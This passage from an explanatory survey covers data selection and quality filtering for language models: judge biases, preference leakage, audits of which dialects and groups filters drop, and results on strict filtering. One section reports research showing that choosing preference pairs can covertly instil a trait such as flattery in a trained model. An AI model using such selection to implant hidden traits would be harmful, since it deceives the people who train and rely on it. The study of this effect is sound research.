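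Newer comparisons find modest gains that depend on the setting. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that random selection beat all but two of the methods tested. The best method, RDS+, matched training on the full pool while using 6 percent of the data (50.8 against 50.9), and beat the full pool when choosing more than a million examples. In *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026), a new method for choosing 10,000 examples improved on the best older one by 1 to 3 percent. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), which covers selection for a known task, finds that no method dominates and that gains shrink as the budget grows.

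*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) finds that models trained on a selected 10 percent of a dataset beat models trained on the full dataset in nearly every evaluation. Selection by IFD gave better results than selection by DEITA on AlpacaEval, but worse results on a set of hard reasoning problems. Selecting by different scores apparently changes the model in different ways.

Selection can also improve imitation itself when developers know which text they want to imitate. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) measures loss on held-out target text, without a judge. Its methods for choosing 8,192 examples beat random selection significantly, and still beat it by a small margin when the pool and the target came from the same dataset.

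### The same taste twice

In the AlpaGasus experiment, one OpenAI model wrote the responses, another selected among them, and a third graded the tuned model's output. If the selecting and grading models both score lists higher, the selection raises the share of lists in the training data, the tuned model learns to write more of them, and the grader gives it higher scores for doing so.

A shared bias can inflate measured gains substantially. In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, quality and error contribute equally to a high score, so answers that the selecting judge scores 2 points above average are, on average, only 1 point better in quality. If the error is a bias toward lists that the grader shares, and the tuned model copies these answers faithfully, the grader will measure a gain of 2 points. A grader without that bias would measure a gain of only 1 point.

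*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured such preferences with pairs of answers that should have tied. In one set, one answer was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long. In another, both answers had the same content, but one used markdown formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type). Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other.

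| Judge | Longer answer | Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Whether judges prefer longer answers now varies from model to model, but a preference for formatting is more widespread. Choosing a grader from another company would not remove it, since Google's, Anthropic's and Meta's judges all strongly favored markdown. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that judges rating answers about images often prefer the wordier of two equivalent answers and tend to give their own answers higher scores.

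*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a judge also favors models that have learned from its own writing. The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 requests, tuned copies of two smaller models on each set of answers, and used the same three models as judges. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a copy's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average over the two judges. For example, a copy that wins 60 percent of the time with its teacher and 40 percent with the other judge averages 50 percent, so its score is 20 percent. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 24 percent with one small model and 28 percent with the other. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero, perhaps because their preferences are similar. Leakage was worst in the smallest models, which the researchers suspect learn little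 beyond recurring features such as format.

In that experiment the judge had written the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) shows that selection alone can also pass on a trait. Its selection method starts with existing pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, it calculates how much a standing instruction, such as one that encourages flattery, raises a teacher model's preference for the response already marked as better. It keeps the pairs with the largest increases. Every model trained on the selected pairs showed more of the targeted trait than one trained on random pairs, even though the teacher had written none of the text. The researchers chose the trait on purpose. A judge might pass on an unnoticed taste in the same way, though presumably more weakly. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports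 a small effect of this kind when the judge only labels which response is better. A model trained on the labels tended to adopt the judge's favorite animal as its own.

Defenders of these methods reply that people share many of the judges' preferences. Three people compared answers from the 13-billion-parameter AlpaGasus and Alpaca models to 160 requests, and AlpaGasus won 63, lost 33 and tied 64. In a similar study of 100 requests, the model tuned on IFD's top 5 percent won 49 and lost 26. Zhao and colleagues told their raters to ignore length, and they still preferred the model tuned on long examples to the full-Alpaca model in 71 percent of 425 comparisons. The judge models also still preferred it when the researchers forced the rival models to write answers of similar length. These gains are therefore unlikely to have come only from a quirk of the judge models.

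But people's tastes only partly match the judges'. When two people looked at 30 of Soumik's formatting pairs, they chose markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it in 73 to 97 percent of the same pairs. And a preference that people share can still mislead. Zhao and colleagues describe earlier work in which human raters scored models tuned on ChatGPT's answers nearly as highly as ChatGPT itself, although tuning had not improved the models' results on standard benchmarks and had sometimes lowered them.

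### Imitating selected answers

An instruction-tuned model reproduces the traits its training examples were selected for. On AlpacaEval, the Llama-2 model tuned on Alpaca's 1,000 longest responses wrote answers about three times as long as those of the model tuned on all of Alpaca. Training included no reward for length. The model learned to write long answers from its examples, and it would presumably have learned to write short ones from 1,000 short examples.

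Language models wrote the responses in Alpaca and Evol-Instruct, and most of those in OpenHermes. A model tuned on a selection from these datasets imitates another model's answers, and only the ones that a judge rated highly or that ran longest. LIMA's examples are closer to human writing, since people wrote nearly all of them. But LIMA's filters removed short replies, personal replies and replies to other people's answers, which make up much of how people ordinarily respond to each other online. Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on an imitator being hard to tell from a person, whereas LIMA aimed for the voice of an AI assistant. However, nothing in LIMA's examples resembles the dangerous behavior that argument is about.

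Even with human examples, a model's grades can improve while its imitation gets worse. ChatGPT gave LIMA's answers higher grades as the model trained for longer, but the model's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose, meaning that it got worse at predicting what people had written. Some of that rise is probably ordinary overfitting to a small dataset. Because perplexity was no guide to answer quality, the team picked the final version by hand, judging answers to 50 other requests. If they had chosen the version with the lowest perplexity, they would have stopped training earlier.

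## Which styles, dialects and people the filters drop

A model trained on filtered text imitates the people whose pages passed the filter, so it matters who they are. Researchers can check which groups a filter favors by running it on texts whose writers or subjects they know something about and comparing scores across groups. Four audits have done this for student journalists, website owners, speakers of African American Language, and people named on web pages.

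### Wealth, schooling and place

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) audited a replica of GPT-3's filter by using it to score 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. School newspapers suit this audit because they contain roughly the same kind of writing by students in different circumstances, and public records describe each school and its neighborhood. The researchers averaged the scores for each school and fitted a regression to estimate the effect of each characteristic with the others held constant. The table gives their significant results for 968 schools, with scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

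| Difference between schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| All local adults have a college degree instead of none | +5.9 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |

Each effect is small, but they add up. For a public school with 250 students in a county that is 80 percent rural, where homes cost $100,000 and 15 percent of adults have degrees, the regression predicts an average score of about 23. For a public school with 2,000 students in an entirely urban county, where homes cost $800,000 and 60 percent of adults have degrees, it predicts about 36. Both schools have 15 students per teacher. Under GPT-3's rule for keeping documents, an article with the lower score has a 0.6 percent chance of being kept, and an article with the higher score has a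 1.2 percent chance.

The regression explains only 14 percent of the variation between schools, and the effects of different school characteristics are hard to separate. Home values stopped being significant when the researchers added students' race to the model, and the rural effect stopped being significant when they added the county's 2016 presidential vote. The share of Black or Hispanic students had no significant effect. The sample covers only schools that used one website template, which probably leaves out the poorest and richest schools.

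The school regression also doesn't control for topic, which had larger effects. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, Gururangan and colleagues found that articles entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, and articles about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. If students at large urban schools write more about national politics and less about school events, topic explains some of the score gap between schools.

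The same team checked the filter against three human standards of good writing. They used it to score 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated as unreliable, and found no significant difference in the scores (p = 0.085). With this many articles, a p-value of that size means that the filter would keep nearly the same share of reliable and unreliable news at any cut-off, with a gap of at most about 2 percentage points, as one would expect of a classifier that counts words.

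They also scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. The filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with examiners' grades. The essay question affected the scores much more. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored 67 points higher than essays on whether it is better to have broad knowledge or to specialize. Essays on the merits of traveling in a tour group, which tend to draw on personal experience, averaged only 5 points. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, the filter favored nonfiction and novels, while poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction.

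None of these standards is neutral. Gururangan and colleagues note that white writers received 84 percent of Pulitzer Prizes over a century. They conclude that any choice of trusted text carries a language ideology, a set of often unspoken beliefs about which ways of using language are better. The news result is harder to explain as a difference in taste, since few developers would want a filter that treats reliable and unreliable reporting alike.

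### Topics, occupations and regions

The second audit, *AboutMe*, covers far more of the web. It collected 10.3 million websites that have a page describing their owner, and used that page to work out the site's topic, whether an individual or an organization runs it, what the owner does and where the owner is based. It then took another page at random from each site and applied ten filters to it: four classifiers with different trusted texts, a perplexity filter, a set of rules and four programs for identifying English.

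For the filters that give a score, the team simulated two policies, one keeping only the top 10 percent of pages and the other dropping only the bottom 10 percent. They used other cut-offs for two of the language identifiers because many scores were tied. If a filter's scores were unrelated to who wrote a page, the strict policy would keep about 10 percent of every group's pages and the lenient one would drop about 10 percent. The table gives the group with the highest rate in each case.

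| Trusted text | Topic kept most | Topic dropped most | Occupation or role kept most | Occupation or role dropped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books, WebText | News, 27% | Homes, 21% | Correspondent, 38% | Home inspector, 33% |
| WebText (pages linked from Reddit) | News, 32% | Real estate, 20% | Game developer, 43% | Home inspector, 31% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News, 28% | Personal blogs, 21% | Correspondent, 32% | Quilter, 25% |
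| Wikipedia | University research, 26% | Cleaning services, 22% | Laureate, 35% | Wedding planner, 21% |
| Wikipedia (perplexity) | Law, 24% | Women's fashion, 24% | Law clerk, 30% | Jewelry designer, 17% |

The occupations a filter keeps depend mostly on the topics it favors. Reddit users often link to pages about software, so a filter built on their links keeps pages by game developers and data scientists. Wikipedia has many articles about music, so a filter built on Wikipedia keeps pages by sopranos, conductors and composers. The Wikipedia filter also drops a fifth of the pages by people who call themselves "momma". The team found a small but significant tendency for pages by people in less prestigious occupations to score lower.

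Occupational vocabulary widened these gaps. Pages in a favored occupation scored even higher when they contained more of its characteristic words, but in the least favored occupations such words made no difference or lowered the score. A classifier that recognized expertise in general would presumably give higher scores for a quilter's technical terms as well as a programmer's.

The filters favored individuals over organizations. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organizations can afford editors. The rules that the developers of the model Gopher devised removed 28.3 percent of organizations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals' pages. Organizations run most online shops, whose pages are often short and consist mainly of product names. Even among pages on the same topic, nearly all the filters removed a larger share of organizations' pages.

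Regional differences came mostly from the language identifiers. One, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from an Eastern Asian site as one from a Northern European site. Some of this gap reflects the mix of sites, since 29 percent of the Eastern Asian ones were about industrial equipment or similar products. But in a regression that held topic and length constant, Asian pages still got the lowest scores from all four identifiers. Among the paragraphs that the identifiers had marked as not English, the team found English text full of foreign names, as well as pages that gave the same text in two languages. They found no significant link between a country's scores and the size of its economy.

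The results probably understate the effect of language identification, because the team had already excluded every page that a common identifier scored as less than 50 percent likely to be English. The sample leaves out websites without a page about their owner. The audit covers neither race nor gender, and it tests filters one at a time, although real pipelines apply several in a row. It also leaves out filters trained on a judge model's ratings, such as FineWeb-Edu's, and the DCLM classifier. Both are now more common than most of the filters it tested.

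### African American Language

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) is the audit most directly relevant to dialect. It compares African American Language (AAL) with White Mainstream English (WME), the variety that American schools and newspapers usually treat as standard. Many African Americans use AAL, though not all, and so do some other people. It is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. For example, a speaker can say "he be driving" to mean that he drives habitually, and can leave out "is" in "he at home".

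The AAL counts for the 12 corpora come from a classifier built from tweets, which estimates how closely a text matches the language of different demographic groups. A page counted as AAL if that was its most probable label. The table shows some of the results.

| Corpus | Main filtering | Pages labeled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Very little | 0.18% |
| C4 before its word blocklist | Rules | 0.11% |
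| C4 | Rules and a word blocklist | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Rules and language identification | 0.03% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Rules and the DCLM classifier | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Classifier trained on a judge model's ratings | 0.0009% |

The share of pages labeled AAL generally falls as filtering gets stricter, but these corpora also differ in the snapshots they use and in how their developers extracted text and removed duplicates. The figure for RedPajama-v2 comes from a sample and could be off by half. The best comparison is between FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu, because FineWeb-Edu was selected from FineWeb. The share is about 30 times smaller in FineWeb-Edu, so a page labeled AAL was about 30 times less likely than an average page to pass the filter. Only 15,907 of FineWeb-Edu's 1.8 billion documents have the label.

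Deas and colleagues tested filters directly on 235,490 texts from RedPajama-v2 that the classifier rated at least 80 percent AAL, and the same number that it rated at least 80 percent WME. They compared the average scores that 16 filters gave each set. Thirteen filters gave the AAL texts lower scores and so were more likely to remove them. One of the 13 detects English and another detects toxic language, so 11 of the 14 quality filters scored AAL lower. Two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as their reference corpus, which is surprising because people often blame the bias on Wikipedia. However, at least two of the three other filters that draw on Wikipedia did give AAL lower scores.

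The results depend heavily on the classifier's labels, and the researchers' own checks give reason to doubt them. Three native speakers of AAL with a background in linguistics read 1,054 texts from C4 and looked for identifiable features of the variety. They found them less often as the classifier's probability rose, in 44.7 percent of texts with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, 30.9 percent of those between 0.8 and 0.9, and 23.0 percent of those above 0.9. Many of the mislabeled texts were lists of search terms and rappers' names, whose vocabulary a classifier trained on tweets mistakes for AAL.

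The filter test used only texts that scored above 0.8, where the readers confirmed the fewest labels. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4 in this respect, more than two thirds of the "AAL" texts in the test contained no recognizable AAL. Filters are supposed to remove lists of search terms, so the test may partly show the filters working as intended. The AAL texts were also shorter, averaging 510 in length compared with 785 for the WME texts. In the school newspapers, a difference of that size would correspond to about 5 points on the GPT-3 filter's scale.

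A further experiment avoided mislabeling by using tweets, hip-hop lyrics and transcripts of interviews with AAL speakers, all of known origin. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the interviews above both the tweets and the lyrics, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. But the experiment had no WME interviews, tweets or lyrics for comparison, so it can't show whether the filters penalize the dialect.

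It is also hard to say how much of a corpus should be in AAL. Deas and colleagues compare their figures with the makeup of the US population, but many AAL speakers write their web pages in mainstream English. The figures measure only online text written in AAL, or in something that resembles it, so they leave out much of what AAL speakers publish.

### People named on web pages

Filters can also change how often particular groups are mentioned in training data. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 pages each from an August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They identified the people named on each page, looked them up in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, and sorted them by gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table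 gives the share of mentions that four of the filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia as trusted text | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Quality classifier, WebText copy as trusted text | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Blocklist of mostly sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
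| Toxicity classifier used for Dolma | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

The quality filters removed mentions of men at a higher rate than mentions of women, and the filters for harmful content mostly did the reverse. The researchers don't explain why the quality filters removed more of the mentions of men. Men made up almost four fifths of the mentions in the raw pages, so the quality filters slightly reduced an existing imbalance. Neither quality filter showed a large or consistent difference in how often it removed mentions of Western and post-colonial people.

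Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested whether quality filters remove toxic text. They counted how many of the sentences flagged as harmful by any of the word lists or toxicity classifiers passed the quality filters. The filter based on the WebText copy kept 55 percent of all sentences and 69.3 percent of the flagged ones. The filter based on Wikipedia kept 85 percent of all sentences, and the paper gives both 90.5 and 93.5 percent for the flagged ones. The filters therefore increased the share of flagged sentences in the text, by about a quarter for the WebText-based filter. The researchers conclude that quality is not a proxy for safety.

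According to the report on *Apertus* (2025), an open family of multilingual models, its developers did not apply their toxicity filter to FineWeb-Edu or DCLM-Edu because they considered the selection for educational content strict enough. They may be right, since the audit tested only classifiers that recognize pages linked from Reddit, and a judge model that grades pages for teaching value works differently.

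The audit covers only people well known enough to have an entry in Wikidata, and it counts sentences about them. A page about a woman may have a male author, and a page that discusses Muslims or immigrants without naming anyone is not in the sample. The harm detectors are also proxies, and they often give conflicting results.

### Word lists and toxicity filters

Filters for harmful content are cruder than quality filters, and there is better evidence that they remove text by and about minorities. C4's developers dropped any page that contained a word from a blocklist of mostly sexual terms. Page counts from Deas and colleagues imply that the blocklist removed about 37 percent of the pages labeled as African American Language (AAL), compared with 8 percent of all pages. Leaving out "is" or "are" was the most frequent AAL feature before filtering, but it was much rarer in the remaining AAL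 text. Such features vary with region and class, so the filter may have removed the language of some AAL speakers more than that of others.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) audited two word lists and two toxicity classifiers on sentences from Common Crawl that mention gender or region of origin. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the list of sexual words flagged 77 percent of those about transgender people and 49 percent of those about people described as cisgender. It flagged 61 percent of those about women and 47 percent of those about men. Because these rates exclude sentences that no filter flagged, they don't measure how likely the list is to drop an ordinary sentence about a transgender person.

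Two linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences the filters flagged. For example, Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged a sentence about scraping the rough skin off a wart to examine it, but an annotator thought that removing the sentence would deprive people of health information. The researchers deliberately picked more sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, which are probably harder to judge, so the 88.5 percent figure doesn't show how often these filters are wrong on the web as a whole. The students also agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

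A blocklist matches a few words regardless of context, so researchers can see at once why it removed a page. It is harder to establish what a quality classifier is removing, because it can reject a page that contains nothing objectionable.

### Dialect, topic and kind of website

Summaries of this research often merge several effects. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that quality filters exclude communities and topics, that they favor text from wealthy, educated, urban areas, and that the filtering pipeline removes minority dialects. Each claim has some support, but a filter can drop a page because of its dialect, its topic, or the kind of website it comes from, and these causes have different remedies.

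The evidence is strongest for an effect of topic. The TOEFL essays come closest to a controlled experiment because they share a genre, a setting and a population of writers, and their average score differed by as much as 67 points depending on the question. In the *AboutMe* regressions, many topics had larger effects on the quality classifiers' scores than the website owner's region or whether the owner was an individual or an organization.

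The type of page also affects how the filters treat a text, separately from its topic. They treat a recipe on a personal blog, in a newspaper and on a shop's product page differently because these pages differ in length, layout and repetition. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts 200 billion tokens of web text by topic and by format, meaning the type of page, and examines how quality filtering changes the mix.

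The evidence is weakest for dialect, because no audit compared the same content on the same kind of page in two dialects. Suppose a filter ignores dialect and keeps 30 percent of articles and posts, but only 2 percent of lyrics pages and keyword lists. If four fifths of the pages labeled AAL are lyrics or lists, but only one fifth of those labeled WME are, the filter will keep 7.6 percent of the AAL pages and 24.4 percent of the WME pages. AAL pages would be about a third as likely to survive, even though dialect did not affect any page's score.

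The classifiers may still be sensitive to dialect. Few trusted texts contain "he be driving", so a classifier trained on them may well lower the score of a page that does. Classifiers that learn from judge models are also sensitive to presentation, since rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the pages' scores. To measure the size of the dialect effect, researchers could ask AAL speakers to write the same story or explanation in both varieties, at the same length, and compare the scores.

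Developers who want to correct the balance need to know which effect they face. The Olmo 3 team ranks pages within each topic, which protects subjects that a filter would otherwise shrink, and *Organize the Web* shows that developers can combine quality filtering with chosen proportions of topics and formats. Neither method would protect a dialect. A cooking post in AAL would still be ranked against cooking posts in mainstream English, and it would rank lower if the filter penalized its grammar.

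### How well models handle the missing varieties

A model will probably be worse at a kind of language that the filter removed, and researchers have measured this for toxicity filters. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports on models trained on web text from which a toxicity filter had removed the worst-scoring part. It compares each model's loss with that of a standard model on the same documents, since some kinds of text are harder to predict to begin with. Filtering raised the loss on every group of texts, but most on text about marginalized groups or in their dialects.

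The standard model predicted text about male and female actors about equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414, but the filtered models did worse on text about the women. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group under the standard model, 3.46 against 3.68 for European Americans, but its loss rose the most after filtering, so the group most affected by filtering can still have a lower loss than others.

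*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) found a similar pattern for detoxification methods, which include steering a model's word choices with a toxicity detector as it writes. Perplexity rose disproportionately on text with features of African American English and on text mentioning minority identities. The models also wrote worse continuations when prompted in African American English, which suggests they had become worse at understanding it.

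Both papers study the removal of toxic language, and toxicity detectors tend to score AAL as more toxic than it is. There seems to be no equivalent measurement for quality filters. None of the four audits involved training a model. Gururangan and colleagues point out that chatbots do worse in conversations with speakers of minority dialects, and that GPT-3 often produces stereotypes when a prompt mentions a minority group. Filtering could explain both findings, but so could the rarity of AAL on the unfiltered web.

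The indirect evidence is mixed. The model that Penedo and colleagues trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted ordinary web text much worse than a model trained on all of FineWeb, and Nait Saada and colleagues found that a strict filter hurts a model most on texts that resemble what the filter discards. Those texts probably include dialect writing. In experiments by Marion and colleagues and by Wettig and colleagues, however, lenient filtering slightly improved the prediction of unfiltered web pages. A mild filter might even help a model with AAL, if it removed the keyword lists and kept what people wrote.

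The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could train small models, as Nait Saada and colleagues did, on the same number of tokens from filtered and unfiltered text, at several keep rates. They could then compare the models' losses on the interview transcripts in AAL and mainstream English that Deas and colleagues ran their filters on.

### Caricature, scarce sources and what speakers want

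Even if filters remove African American Language (AAL), some of what they remove may be better left out. When annotators found AAL features in a C4 text, they judged in 51 percent of cases that a native speaker was unlikely to have written it. They thought most of those texts were not written by a person. Others came from corporate social media accounts that used AAL expressions to sell things. At least 12 percent of the C4 pages labeled AAL shared a run of eight tokens with known hip-hop lyrics. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but few people talk to a chatbot the way a rapper performs, and pretraining data doesn't mark which passages are songs.

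The annotators also considered 28.9 percent of the AAL texts left in C4 inappropriate for a model to generate, and thought 24.5 percent reinforced stereotypes. But they agreed only slightly about what was inappropriate, and no more than expected by chance about stereotypes, so both figures depend a lot on who was asked. Adding more of this material to a corpus would increase the amount of AAL without representing its speakers any better. Deas and colleagues therefore distinguish the quantity of AAL in a corpus from its quality, meaning how faithfully it reflects the way people really speak.

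They also suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters. Most filters scored transcripts of natural conversation above lyrics and tweets, but such transcripts are scarce online, so loosening the filters would mainly let in more lyrics and tweets. Even in RedPajama-v2, which has had almost no filtering, fewer than one page in 500 has the AAL label. Filters can still greatly reduce that small share, as the drop from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu shows. A developer who wanted the model to know the dialect would probably have to add suitable text, much as OpenAI added trusted corpora to GPT-3's training data.

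Deas and colleagues warn that collecting more of a community's language without its involvement could threaten people's privacy. *AboutMe* notes that some writers would welcome having their work filtered out because they don't want companies to train models on it.

Another reply is that many speakers don't want a chatbot to write in their dialect. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), text chatbots that used African American English did no better with users than those that used standard English, even among people who speak the dialect. But users preferred an African American voice in spoken conversations. Deas and colleagues cite the paper as showing that African American users prefer chatbots that write in mainstream English, which is slightly stronger than the paper's conclusion. Participants also judged prepared examples instead of talking with the chatbots.

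This preference concerns what a model writes, whereas the main worry about filtering is what it understands. A person who types in AAL may want a reply in mainstream English, but will still want the model to understand the question. *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, a 2025 survey paper, asked people whether they would like a system that always uses AAL, one that lets them choose in its settings, or one that detects how they are speaking and matches it. The last option requires a model that can recognize the dialect.

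Developers can also handle the two abilities at different stages. If the LIMA team's hypothesis is right, a model could learn to read AAL from its pretraining corpus and still answer in mainstream English because its instruction examples are written that way. Users' preferences about a chatbot's voice would then be a reason to choose the instruction data carefully, but not to filter AAL out of the pretraining text.

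## What happens to the model when the filter is tightened

After choosing a filter, developers must decide how much of the pool it should remove. A stricter filter would always produce a better model if scores measured quality perfectly and text were unlimited. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), Leo Gao of EleutherAI, an open research group, tested whether stricter filtering always helps. Gao found that a strict text filter did harm, and seems to have been the first to attribute such harm to Goodhart's law.

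### Scores that rise and then fall

Gao copied GPT-3's selection rule, using a fastText classifier trained to tell Reddit-linked pages from raw Common Crawl. The rule gets stricter as its parameter α increases, and across six values of α it discarded between 41 and 93 percent of documents. Every filtered set held 40 gigabytes of text, about as much as people then used for a model of this size, so stricter filtering required more raw pages. The last column shows roughly how much raw text each filter needed, assuming that kept and discarded pages are equally long.

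| α | Documents discarded | Raw text needed for 40 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 68 GB |
| 2 | 64% | 110 GB |
| 3 | 76% | 167 GB |
| 4 | 83% | 239 GB |
| 5 | 88% | 323 GB |
| 8 | 93% | 584 GB |

Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each set for the same number of steps and tested it on 13 tasks. As the filter tightened, average accuracy rose and then fell. On several tasks, scores stayed near chance or varied too much to show a trend, but most of the others followed the same pattern. On almost every task, a less filtered model did better than the most heavily filtered one. The best filter setting differed from task to task. Accuracy on PubmedQA, which asks about medical abstracts, dropped suddenly.

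Those results are measurements, although Gao's error bars reflect only the number of test questions, not how much two training runs on the same text would differ. Gao suspects the cause is regressional Goodhart, in which pages that merely look like the trusted ones make up a growing share of what passes the filter, but says this is speculation. Regressional errors don't have to produce a fall in performance, because if the errors are normally distributed, a stricter threshold still yields better pages on average.

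Gao's other experiment suggests a different cause, the loss of whole kinds of text. Gao trained a second classifier to tell books from Reddit-linked pages and ran it on the filtered sets. The share of book-like text stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60 percent of documents, then dropped sharply. A filter that favored good writing of every sort should have raised that share, because junk doesn't resemble books. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear earlier. In both cases the text declined before the matching test score did. For LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage from a book, the gap was about 20 percentage points of discarded text.

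One weakness of this check is that the second classifier only distinguishes books from Reddit-linked pages, and junk resembles neither. When a filter replaces junk with Reddit-like pages, the average "book" score can fall even if every book-like page survives. Gao also didn't train a model with the missing text put back, which would have shown whether its absence lowered the model's scores. Tighter filtering doesn't always lower accuracy. Nait Saada and colleagues saw it drop at the strictest setting for only one of their five filters.

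### Training on the unfiltered web

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked how good a model a given pool can produce if compute is no object. They define the value of a dataset D as the best loss that any amount of training can reach:

L*(D) = min over M and N of loss(D, M, N),

where M is the number of parameters and N the number of training steps. To estimate it, they trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters for widely varying lengths of time, often passing over the same text many times.

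Their smallest pool was a random sample of 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token collection of Common Crawl text from before 2023. They compared it with five versions of the pool made with filters from the DCLM pipeline.

| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has at least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Page is not too repetitive | 45.3% | 304 million |
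| Page is in English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| All the rules used for RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 million |
| RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and DCLM's quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The smallest model, at 15 million parameters, did better on the four loosest of the five filtered sets than on the unfiltered pool, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models of 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered pool gave better results than all five filtered sets after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The unfiltered pool went from the worst of the six datasets with little compute to the best with the most compute.

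The researchers measured success by the average loss on three other datasets: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, which is machine-written. Because C4 and FineWeb-Edu are themselves filtered, these tests should have favored models trained on filtered text, but a large model predicted such text better when trained on the raw web. Results on three sets of benchmark questions were noisier but showed roughly the same trends.

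With a large enough model and enough training, the raw pool and the looser filters beat the DCLM filter even when it supplied 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. Mohri and colleagues ran this test because 14 million tokens might be too few for a model to learn much from, whatever their quality.

They also deliberately added junk, either random strings of letters or up to eight times the pool's size in extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt small models. But at 330 million parameters, every mixture with shuffled pages except the largest overtook the clean pool after about 11 billion tokens of training. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together. The researchers' example is "The capital of France is Paris", which links France with Paris in any order.

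The benefit disappeared when the researchers measured only the first few tokens of each page. At the start of a page, nothing indicates whether the rest will be shuffled, so the model has to allow for both possibilities. After a few words, the context makes this clear. A large model trained on unfiltered text can apparently learn to recognize junk and predict it where the context suggests junk, without predicting ordinary prose much worse. The researchers illustrate this mathematically with a linear model that has a limited number of components. If the training data mix several unrelated tasks, a model with enough components fits them all without interference, while a smaller one can fit only some of them.

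### When pages are wrong

Mohri and colleagues expect a different result from pages that look normal but contain false statements. Their appendix works out when a filter would help with these. Suppose that a large model answers a question in proportion to the relevant pages it has read. Let p be the share of those pages that give the right answer, a the fraction of the right pages that pass the filter, and b the fraction of the wrong ones. Filtering then lowers the loss on the question by

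−log₂ (p + (1 − p) · b/a) bits.

The filter helps only if it keeps a smaller share of wrong pages (b) than of right pages (a). If half the pages are right and the filter keeps right pages at twice the rate of wrong ones, the gain is 0.42 bits. If 90 percent are right, the same filter gains only 0.07 bits. If it keeps both at the same rate, it gains nothing. Gururangan and colleagues found roughly equal rates when they ran their copy of GPT-3's filter on reliable and unreliable news.

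To see how often the web is wrong, the researchers searched Common Crawl for pages related to test questions in four subjects and had GPT5-mini sort them. Pages supporting the correct answer outnumbered pages contradicting it by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. Under the formula, even a perfect filter would gain only about 0.1 bits at that ratio. But the subjects were school topics such as astronomy and world religions, where serious sources mostly agree. The ratio might be much worse for health claims or politics.

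### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny, so the team repeated the comparison between the raw pool and the RefinedWeb rules on pools of up to 10 billion tokens. The larger the pool, the more passes a model needed before training on the raw text gave better results than training on the filtered text. A one-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the smallest pool, three over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. For an 80-million-parameter model trained on the largest pool, the raw text never overtook the filtered text. Larger models again needed fewer passes.

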